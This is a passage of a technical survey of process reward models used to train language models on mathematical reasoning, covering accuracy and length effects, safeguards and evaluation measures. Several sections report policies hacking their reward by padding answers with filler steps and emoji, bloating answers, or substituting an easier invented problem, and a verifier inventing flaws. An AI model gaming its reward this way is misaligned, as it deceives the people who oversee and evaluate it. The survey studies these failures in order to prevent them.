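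Accuracy gains are also hard to attribute to a PRM, because much cruder rewards can produce them. Xin and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on a reward that never used the correct answer. An answer received 1 for giving its result in a valid format, plus a length reward. The length reward rose from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at half the maximum length, then fell to −1 at the maximum. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

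| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (extra maths training) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Mistral-7B (maths version) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's 3.8-point lead over training on correct answers isn't meaningful, because 2.2 of those points come from solving two more AIME 2024 problems. Its 20-point gain over the untrained model is much too large for a few extra problems to explain.

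Much of the gain from the format reward may come from making answers readable to the checker. In a separate test on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy by a similar amount, from 61.7% to 70.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model could solve 94.0% of the problems, compared with 94.4% after training on either correct answers or format and length, so training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

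Training on PURE's step scores alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 10 points. The test sets differ, so one gain can't be subtracted from the other, but a gain of this size doesn't show that the PRM was distinguishing sound steps from unsound ones. The PRM might have produced it just by giving higher scores to complete, tidy solutions of moderate length. A run with only format and length rewards would be a useful baseline for PRM experiments, especially those that use Qwen's maths models. The format reward alone did less for Mistral, which gained 4.1 points from it, compared with 9.3 from training on correct answers.

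In the same study, training the 7-billion-parameter model on correct answers, without a PRM, made its answers shorter. Chen and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model was also trained without a PRM, but its answers became longer.

### Step-GRPO

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, used step scores to reduce overthinking, which means writing far more than a problem needs. The smaller Skywork PRM scores each step, and the method combines the scores as

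reward = (weighted average of step scores) / ln(n + e)

where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.718. The weights favour early steps and steps with high scores, whereas PURE puts most of the weight on the worst step. The full reward combines this quantity with rewards for a correct answer and a valid format, in the ratio 3:4:1.

The divisor penalises length. If every step scores 0.8, a five-step answer gets a reward of 0.39 and a twenty-step answer gets 0.26, so the reward favours fewer steps even if the PRM's step scores don't depend on length.

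| Policy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | AMC 2023 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% | 11,815 | 71.5% | 7,906 |
| The same model after Step-GRPO | 36.7% | 2,779 | 76.5% | 3,146 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.2% | 2,159 | 26.4% | 1,554 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct after Step-GRPO | 20.0% | 2,960 | 50.1% | 1,892 |

The first policy's answers became 76% shorter on AIME and 60% shorter on AMC, while its accuracy rose. The second policy's answers were 37% and 22% longer than those of the Qwen model in the row above, but that model is the base version, and training began from the instruction-tuned version.

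The PRM, the divisor and the 4,000-token training limit could each have contributed to the shortening. The limit alone probably can't explain a 76% reduction, because Wang and colleagues saw a 26% reduction with the same limit and a different starting model. The size of the reduction is uncertain too. The paper gives an evaluation limit of 8,000 tokens, but the untrained model's AIME answers average 11,815 tokens, so the figures before and after training may come from different test conditions.

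Li and colleagues also compared several rules for combining the PRM's step scores, using the Qwen policy. Answers grew steadily longer with the minimum, mean or maximum score, but became shorter late in training with the weighted version. The PRM was the same in every run, so it can't explain this difference. Li and colleagues credit the weights, but the divisor seems a simpler explanation. They could test this by giving every step the same score and keeping the divisor. If answers still became shorter, the PRM's scores could not be the cause.

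### Isolating the reward model's share

The most direct test is to replace the PRM and keep everything else the same, including the algorithm, combining rule, problems, batch settings, token limit and random seeds. Each version needs several seeds. Han and colleagues' reward lengthened the smaller model's answers by 22% under GRPO and shortened the larger model's by 8%. Some of that difference may be chance, because their length table doesn't report the spread between seeds.

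Accuracy should be compared at a fixed token limit, and preferably at several. Nohara and colleagues trained policies on outcome rewards with length penalties of different strengths. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, it reached 19.5% and its answers exceeded 12,000 tokens. A PRM could therefore raise accuracy just by making answers shorter. The fairest comparison is with a policy trained on outcome rewards and a length penalty, set so that its answers have the same average length as those of the PRM-trained policy. In one of Singh and colleagues' runs, however, accuracy fell while length stayed the same, so equal length doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

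Average length also needs to be reported separately for right and wrong answers, because a change in accuracy alone can change the overall average. Chen and colleagues measured a model that got 84% of MATH problems right, with right answers averaging 3,792 tokens and wrong ones 10,485. If its accuracy rose to 90% and both averages stayed the same, its overall average would fall by 8%. In one of Han and colleagues' comparisons, right answers became 5% shorter and wrong ones 8% longer, but the overall average rose only 2%. Separate averages can also mislead, because a policy that starts solving harder problems adds their long solutions to the "right" group. Comparing answers to the same problems reduces this effect.

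Finally, researchers can rewrite answers from before and after training to the same length and score them again with the PRM. The rewriting must leave mistakes in place, since correcting them would also change the scores. If most of the gain in reward disappears, most of it came from length. Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test did something similar for style. Rescoring measures how much of the reward depended on length, but only the runs with different PRMs can show whether that dependence made the policy write more.

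## Which safeguards let step scores help without being exploited?

Step scores have helped most reliably when the policy also earns a reward for correct final answers. The other safeguards mostly keep the step scores from outweighing that reward. Compared with rewarding only correct final answers, these methods improve accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about six points, and few of them keep answers short.

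Some researchers improve the PRM by correcting its scores for length or training it on adversarial examples. Most don't modify the PRM and instead change how the policy update uses its scores. PURE, for example, uses the minimum of the step scores.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues, whose policy padded its answers with one-word steps and emoji, proposed two fixes in 2024. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every step score and replaces any positive result with 0:

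reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.3 loses 0.5. Steps can therefore lose reward but never earn it. The second fix, Delta, is the reversed form of score differences described earlier. In an answer of n steps,

reward for step k = r_k − r_(k+1) if k < n − 1

reward for step n − 1 = r_(n−1)

reward for step n = 0

The last step gets no step reward because the answer check already covers it.

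The table applies both rules to the four solutions from the earlier comparison of combining rules.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip (η = 0.8) | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| B: A with four filler steps | 5.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| C: one empty sentence | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| D: right | 2.7 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under both rules, A and B get the same total, so padding no longer raises the score. But neither rule alone puts D first, because D ties with the empty sentence under Clip and with the wrong answers under Delta. Both rules also need the reward for a right answer, which Gao and colleagues gave five times the weight of the step scores. Adding 5 to D's total puts it clearly ahead under both rules. Under the plain sum, D would get 7.7 with that reward, and B could overtake it with two more filler steps.

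Each rule can still be exploited. Under Clip, each additional step can lose reward, so the policy can gain by merging steps. Delta credits each step with its own score, so a step that the PRM scores too highly still becomes more likely.

Gao and colleagues compared the rules by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for five passes over the training problems. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks the most probable next token.

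| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% (after one pass) |
| Right answers and standardised step scores | 29.7% (after two passes), 12.4% (after five) |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but the evidence that they make the PRM useful is much weaker. The best result is 0.9 points above training with a reward for correct answers alone, and with 5,000 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

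Across six Qwen models, including the one above, adding step scores with both rules raised this kind of accuracy by 0.4 points on average, though one model got worse. When the models sampled their answers at random instead, accuracy rose for all six, by 1.2 points on average. Step scores with both rules therefore probably give a small benefit.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Clip and Delta block padding, but the policy with the highest return may still not be the one that gets the most answers right. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that certain additions to the reward can't cause this problem. Their theorem covers reinforcement learning in general. It starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far. When a step takes the text from state s to state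 s′, the reward increases by

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Any policy that was optimal without these additions is still optimal with them, and no other policy becomes optimal.

The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the current state, not on what the policy writes later. The formula must also use the same γ as training, and all finished answers must have the same potential, normally 0.

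The reason is easiest to see without discounting. The additions then cancel in pairs, as score differences do, leaving only −Φ(bare problem). This amount is the same for every answer to the problem, so the additions can't change which answer has the highest return.

A PRM score can serve as the potential because it depends only on the text so far. Suppose the PRM scores the problem alone at 0.4, and the score rises to 1.0 over the course of a solution. The rise adds 0.6 to the reward, and the potential's drop to 0 at the end subtracts 1.0, for a total of −0.4. A wrong solution that the PRM mistakenly scores at 1.0 also gets −0.4, so the inflated score doesn't increase its total reward.

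Delta almost meets the conditions. If the potential is minus the PRM score, Delta gives the required reward everywhere except at the start, where it leaves out the change in potential from the bare problem to step 1. Its rewards therefore add up to the first step's score, which the policy can influence, rather than the fixed score of the bare problem.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two extensions of the theorem to PRMs. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching, subtracts an answer's mean step score from each of its step scores. Solution A's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 become +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4. The new scores add up to zero in every answer, so the answers' total rewards differ only in the outcome reward.

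The other method is Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS). Let U be the total of the step scores that the best policy would receive, or 0 if that total is negative. ADOPS raises a right answer's step total to at least U and caps a wrong answer's step total just below 1 + U. A right answer also receives an outcome reward of 1, so its total reward is always higher than a wrong answer's.

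To test these methods, Forbes and colleagues rescored about 84,000 existing answers to 5,750 questions in VersaPRM, a dataset covering many subjects. Each reasoning step has a label of 1 (good) or −1 (poor). They added the labels to the outcome reward and found the answer to each question with the highest total. Wrong answers with the highest total made up 3.2% of the dataset under the plain sum, 13.5% under Delta and none under the two new methods.

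Delta's 13.5% is probably less serious than it looks. If the two rewards have equal weight, a right answer with a good first line normally gets 2 under Delta, while a wrong answer gets at most 1. A wrong answer can therefore rank first only when the dataset has almost no usable right answer to that question. Most of the 13.5% probably comes from questions where every answer was wrong, so there was no right answer for Delta to draw the policy away from.

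### Why an unchanged optimum isn't enough

Forbes and colleagues trained no policy, and the theorem doesn't show what training would produce. It concerns the policy with the highest expected return, whereas a real training run makes a few hundred or thousand updates, each based on a handful of answers per problem. Early in training, a problem's group of sampled answers often contains no right answer, and then only the step scores determine which answers become more likely. If fluent filler scores well, the policy may stop sampling the right answers that would later have corrected it.

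How the training code assigns credit also matters. GRPO's process-supervised form credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, on the assumption that a step can't affect earlier rewards. Subtracting the answer's mean reward from each step's reward breaks this assumption, because each new step changes the mean and therefore every earlier reward.

Suppose the first step scores 0.5, and the policy can follow it with a filler step that scores 0.95 or a useful step that scores 0.7. Subtracting each answer's mean step score (0.725 with the filler step, 0.6 with the useful one) leaves +0.225 for the filler step and +0.1 for the useful step. The update favours the filler, even though the adjusted step scores in each answer sum to zero. If the code instead credits every token with the answer's total, the step scores cancel out and training is the same as with the outcome reward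 alone.

The guarantee doesn't cover length either. Under an outcome reward, every correct answer earns the same total, so a 5,000-token solution scores as well as a 500-token one. A PRM that serves only as a baseline has a similar guarantee about the optimum, which also doesn't cover length.

### Normalising the two rewards separately

*PAPO* (March 2026) compares several ways of balancing a process score against the outcome reward. A general language model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads the whole solution alongside a reference solution and scores the reasoning 0 if it is fatally flawed, 0.5 if it has minor problems and 1 if it is fully correct. Each answer gets only one score, so the score can't show which step went wrong. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained by GRPO on 20,000 mathematics problems with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty.

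When the score was the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, reached 44.0% by training step 300. The answers then began to get longer, and accuracy fell to 29.6% by about step 600 and to 2.4% within the next 100 steps. The answers eventually reached about 6,500 tokens, and the reward rose to its maximum.

The policy in Rahman and colleagues' experiments found a version of the exploit in which it added an easier problem and solved it. On one hard number theory problem, three sampled answers began with relevant work, then switched to the same unrelated question about vectors and answered it.

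Multiplying the score by the outcome reward removes this exploit, because a wrong answer always earns 0. But accuracy peaked at 46.7% when training with this product, barely above the 46.3% from the outcome reward alone.

The method that did better keeps GRPO's usual advantage for the outcome reward, A_out, and adds a second one:

A_proc = (score − mean of right answers) / (standard deviation of right answers)

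The second advantage is 0 for wrong answers, and right answers get it only when the group has at least two right answers. The example below applies the three rewards to an invented group of eight answers.

| Answers | Process score | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, product | Advantage, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, sound reasoning | 1 | +1.00 | +1.21 | +1.58 |
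| One right, minor errors | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.13 | −0.73 |
| Four wrong | not used | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 |

The product still slightly encourages the right answer with flawed reasoning, while separate normalisation discourages it. When every answer in a group is right, A_out is 0 and the product equals the process score, so the two methods give identical advantages. *PAPO* partly attributes the product's weak results to these groups, but the difference must come from mixed groups, where separate normalisation puts more weight on the quality of the reasoning.

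The table shows accuracy on OlympiadBench for five policies, averaged over three random seeds.

| Policy | Outcome only | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2% | 73.4% |

This is stronger evidence than most PRM experiments offer. The gains are larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, and one of the policies isn't a Qwen model.

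Two controls with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the content of the judge's scores matters, not just the extra variation they add among right answers, which could keep training going once most groups contain only right answers. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones left accuracy at 37.4% or 38.5%, compared with 43.0% for the outcome reward alone. Scoring right answers by their length briefly raised accuracy to 47.0%, but it ended at 40.5%. With the judge's scores, the policy in this comparison finished at 49.7%.

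Answers still grew long with this safeguard, reaching about 4,600 tokens, compared with about 1,700 with the product. Some of the extra text is checking. On problems solved by both this policy and one trained on outcomes alone, 47.7% of this policy's answers contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% of the other's. But without a comparison at equal length, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from writing more. Any preference the judge has for longer correct answers would still affect the policy. The method also needs a known answer for every problem, plus a reference solution for the judge.

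### Giving each segment its own score

*PRPO*, from January 2026, uses a PRM that scores parts of a solution, and it keeps those scores separate. A simpler and more common method adds the average step score to the outcome reward, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In PRPO, a token's advantage is

(its segment's PRM score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − group mean)

The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They stay fixed throughout training, whatever the PRM's actual scores are.

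For example, an answer might have two segments that score 0.9 and 0.3. The outcome reward is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the group mean is 0. The segments then get advantages of +2.38 and +0.31 if the answer is right, and +0.38 and −1.69 if it is wrong. Adding the average score to the outcome reward would instead give the whole answer a reward of 1.6 if right or −0.4 if wrong.

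PRPO can therefore encourage a sound opening in an answer that later fails, but it can also encourage a bad segment that the PRM overrates, even when the answer check has caught the mistake. However, it removes the direct reward for extra steps by cutting each answer into at most six segments, at points where the policy was least certain about the next token.

The results on 500 MATH problems don't show that this extra detail helps much.

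| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Outcome and average step score | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

PRPO beats the average by two problems with the smaller policy and five with the larger one. Its leads over the outcome reward, 16 and 11 problems, are more promising, but each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The runs also stopped at different times. With the smaller policy, the outcome-only run stopped after two passes over the training data and the PRPO run after eight.

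The ablations show how fragile the method is. Splitting answers into equal parts instead of at uncertain points reduced the smaller policy's accuracy to 29.8%, and splitting them at random reduced it to 2.4%. When the mean and standard deviation of the current PRM scores replaced the two fixed numbers, accuracy peaked at a respectable 64.0% but fell almost to zero from the sixth pass. An outcome reward doesn't protect the policy from a badly scaled or placed process reward.

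Training the larger policy on process advantages alone shortened its answers until they were meaningless strings. The outcome reward may partly explain why the full method avoids this, but it includes the length penalty, which equals the number of tokens divided by 1,024 for answers longer than 1,024 tokens. Taken literally, this formula gives a correct 1,100-token answer a reward of 1 − 1.07 = −0.07, so the outcome reward strongly discourages answers above the threshold regardless of the PRM.

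Format rules like those Rahman and colleagues used are easy to add to any of these rewards, but they do nothing about faulty or padded reasoning before the answer.

### Updating the reward model during training

A PRM that stays fixed while the policy changes has two problems. The policy starts producing text unlike the PRM's training data, and the PRM scores such text less reliably. Also, if the score estimates the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer, the correct score changes as the policy does. For example, the starting policy might complete a half-finished solution correctly 30% of the time, and the trained policy 70% of the time.

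Retraining the PRM along the way would address both problems, but new step labels are expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid them by using the implicit rewards described earlier, which need only outcome labels. Their method, PRIME, repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems, and a program checks them.
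2. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM assigns an implicit reward to every token.
4. The results of the answer check become labels for one update of the PRM.
5. The policy is updated on both kinds of reward.

Without discounting, the advantage of token t is

(sum over tokens from t onwards of: token reward − average token reward in the other answers) + (outcome − average outcome of the other answers)

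The PRM and its reference model both start as copies of the initial policy, so every token reward is 0 at first and no separate PRM training is needed.

Cui and colleagues tested the updates by freezing a PRM in one run and updating it in another. As the policy trained, they measured how accurately each PRM separated right answers from wrong ones. The frozen PRM started out accurate but gradually got worse, while the updated one improved. The policy trained with the updated PRM also did better. A PRM that began as a copy of the policy worked better than one that had first trained on 500,000 extra examples. Cui and colleagues suspect that the copy was a better fit for the policy's own text.

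After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% accuracy on seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. With three other algorithms, including GRPO, the gains were 1.7 to 3.6 points.

Updating the PRM keeps it good at sorting whole answers but not necessarily at scoring steps, because training constrains only an answer's total reward. If a right answer has three steps and a total of 3, the rewards 1, 1 and 1 fit the label as well as 3, 0 and 0. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the PRM can therefore reward features, such as formatting, that merely tend to accompany right answers.

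They address this by training the PRM after every token, so that the average token reward so far is high if the answer ends up right and low if it ends up wrong. A token's contribution to the policy's reward is then the change it makes to the running total. They also keep updating the PRM on the policy's latest answers, giving more weight to the rarer result. If 90% of the answers to a problem are right, each right answer gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9. Without this weighting, the PRM could do well on easy problems just by predicting success.

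They compared the new PRM with PRIME and with outcome-only GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Policy | Outcome only | PRIME | GRPO with the new PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

PRIME's advantage is much smaller here than in its original tests, and it disappears with the Llama models. The policies, tests and baseline algorithm all differ, so these results don't refute the earlier one, but they make a reliable four-point gain look unlikely. The new PRM helps the Qwen models by about two or three points and the Llama models by very little. An updated PRM may help less when the policy solves so few problems, because the PRM has few right answers to learn from.

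### Improving a verifier and a policy in turn

PRIME needs a known answer for every problem, which rules out most proofs. DeepSeek listed the resources needed for retraining among its reasons for not using PRMs in R1, but ten months later it repeatedly retrained a learned verifier to teach a model to write proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a verifier that reads a complete proof, writes an analysis of it, and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Like the judge in *PAPO*, the verifier does not score each step separately.

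The verifier earned its reward by matching human experts' scores, so it could be rewarded for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. These ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training, so they may overstate the improvement.

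The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. For a response in the required format, its reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-analysis)

A policy that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets a reward of 0. If it admits that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can get 0.24. This removes the incentive to bluff, as long as the verifier spots the error.

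To keep the verifier ahead of the policy, Shao and colleagues alternated between training the two. The improved policy produced proofs that were harder to judge, and these became new training data for the verifier. To label each proof, they ran the verifier many times and used repeated meta-checks to confirm any flaws it found. If the meta-checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. It received a 1 if they confirmed no flaws. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

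Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs, so those results don't depend on the verifier's scores. Using a lot of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A learned verifier can therefore be part of successful training even when there are no final answers to check. But Shao and colleagues didn't also train a policy against a frozen verifier, so it isn't clear how much of this success came from retraining the verifier.

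## Which measures of a reward model predict the policy it will train?

No single measure of a reward model reliably predicts how well a policy will learn from it. Benchmarks test whether a process reward model (PRM) can find mistakes in a fixed set of solutions. In training, its scores must separate the policy's own good answers from its bad ones, and those answers change as the policy learns. The most informative measures are therefore probably how accurately the reward model ranks those answers and how far apart it scores them. Most of the evidence comes from reward models that score whole answers, so it applies to PRMs only indirectly.

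### Finding mistakes in a fixed set of solutions

PRM developers often report an F1 score on *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of 3,400 human-labelled solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, the PRM has to identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. If the PRM outputs numbers, its answer is the first step that scores below a threshold, which is 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

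F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed solutions) × (accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two)

The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists results for one PRM that found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed solutions to a set of olympiad problems but passed 95.0% of the correct ones. Its F1 score was 7.7, while the ordinary average of the two accuracies was 49.5.

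ProcessBench ignores every step after the first error, because it is debatable whether a step that follows logically from a mistake is correct. Training still uses the scores of those steps. *MPBench* (2025) has a separate test for finding all the errors, on the grounds that rewards used in training need this finer detail. The threshold also discards information, because a wrong step that scores 0.49 counts the same as one that scores 0.01, although the two can have very different effects on the return.

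Song, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced PRMBench, which covers more kinds of mistakes. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and used GPT-4o to insert contradictions, false statements, missing conditions or redundant steps. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Its main score combines an F1 score for sound steps with one for faulty steps, and random guessing scores 50.

The test for redundant steps is the most relevant to answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 49.0 on it and PURE's PRM scored 49.2, compared with 80.2 for people, so these PRMs are no better than chance at spotting steps that add nothing. A PRM meant to score correctness doesn't have to spot them, but when it can't, only the combining rule can discourage padding.

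The table shows Song and colleagues' results alongside the ProcessBench scores that Feng and colleagues list. The last column gives the average accuracy on two mathematics tests when each PRM chose among eight answers per problem from the reasoning model QwQ.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench, overall | PRMBench, redundant steps | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 49.0 | 73.4% |
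| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 56.4 | 75.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 74.3% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 | 46.4 | 73.0% |

Across seven PRMs, Song and colleagues found almost no relationship between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But the seven accuracies all lie between 72.7% and 75.1%, so chance could easily have determined their order. I think best-of-8 barely distinguishes these PRMs, so the result doesn't show that finding errors is irrelevant.

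### Wrong steps that the PRM approves

On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 95% of the correct steps but also approved 69% of the wrong ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, attribute such false positives partly to training data like PRM800K, in which 73% of the steps are correct. They retrained the PRM on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution, teaching it to score the correct step higher. The share of wrong steps it approved fell to 47%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4% to 13%. Its overall PRMBench score rose only from 65.5 to 68.0, which does not reflect how much the balance between the two kinds of error changed.

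They argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives, and prove it for a simple case of best-of-N. Suppose a share p of the policy's answers is right, and the reward model approves all of those plus a share α of the wrong ones. With enough samples, best-of-N amounts to picking an approved answer at random, so accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 20% of the policy's answers are right (p = 0.2) and the reward model accepts all of them along with 10% of the wrong ones (α = 0.1), the ceiling on accuracy is 71%, however many answers the policy writes. Without false positives the ceiling is 100%, and rejecting right answers only increases the number of samples needed. When a reward model also accepts wrong answers, rejecting right ones lowers the ceiling. If the model in the example rejects half of the right answers, the ceiling drops to 56%.

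Training can do worse than the best-of-N ceiling because best-of-N can only choose from what the starting policy writes. A bad answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost never appear among 16 samples, but if it appears during a long training run and scores well, the policy can learn to write it every time. Tests of robustness to edits can miss failures in a similar way. When Tiwari and colleagues padded or rephrased solutions, the scores from Qwen's PRM barely changed. But those edits kept the solution in place, and the policy they trained on the PRM's scores learned to leave the solution out.

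The false-positive rate can also make a PRM look worse than it is. If a PRM scores every step 0.3 too high, many wrong steps will clear the threshold. But the extra 0.3 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, as long as the step scores are combined by mean or minimum and not by sum.

### Ranking the policy's own answers

A reward model with higher benchmark accuracy can even train a worse policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. They trained five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that answers general requests, each on a different mixture of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They used a separate, high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They made a sixth reward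 model by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing any ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Squeezed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
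| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Among the five trained reward models, the one that did best on the dataset did worst on the policy's answers. Reward models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the policy's answers were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

The equivalent for a PRM is to sample solutions from the policy and have people, or a much stronger model, label the steps. This costs more than running a benchmark, and the result goes out of date when the policy changes, as happened with the frozen PRM in the PRIME experiments.

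### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance, in the last column of the table, measures how far apart the scores are. For a given problem, it is the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A, B, C and D, with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A narrow reward model ranks them correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.53. A wide reward model ranks C above B, but its scores range from 0.1 to 0.9.

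| Answer | Narrow: score | Minus mean | Divided by SD | Wide: score | Minus mean | Divided by SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.53 | +0.015 | +1.34 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| B | 0.52 | +0.005 | +0.45 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.51 | −0.005 | −0.45 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| D (worst) | 0.50 | −0.015 | −1.34 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

The narrow model ranks all six pairs correctly and the wide model ranks five of them correctly, but the variance of the wide model's scores is 680 times as large (0.085 against 0.000125). Plain policy-gradient training changes each answer's probability in proportion to its score minus the mean score. The wide model therefore raises the probability of A and lowers that of D much faster, so average true quality at first rises 22 times as fast, even though the model wrongly scores C above B.

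Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a 680-fold drop in variance makes this minimum time 8.8 times as long. The gradient shrinks as the variance does. A small gradient could in principle grow quickly, but they show that low variance also limits how fast the gradient itself can change. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

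Two further theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy well and others badly, so the theorems don't imply that accurate reward models tend to be slow.

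The other theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, if answers x and y are both good, one reward model might give a high score only to x and another only to y. A policy that sometimes writes x but almost never y gets varied scores from the first model and nearly constant scores from the second, so it learns better from the first. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes y but almost never x. Similarly, a PRM that gives every crude attempt about 0.1 but separates polished solutions well would suit a strong policy better than a weak one.

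Experiments with four public reward models and several small policies supported this, because the best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on a standard benchmark produced the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with that model increased its own score more than training with the others increased theirs, but it did not produce the largest increase in true reward.

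Across the six reward models in the Pythia experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data. Accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28, and accuracy on the dataset's answers −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

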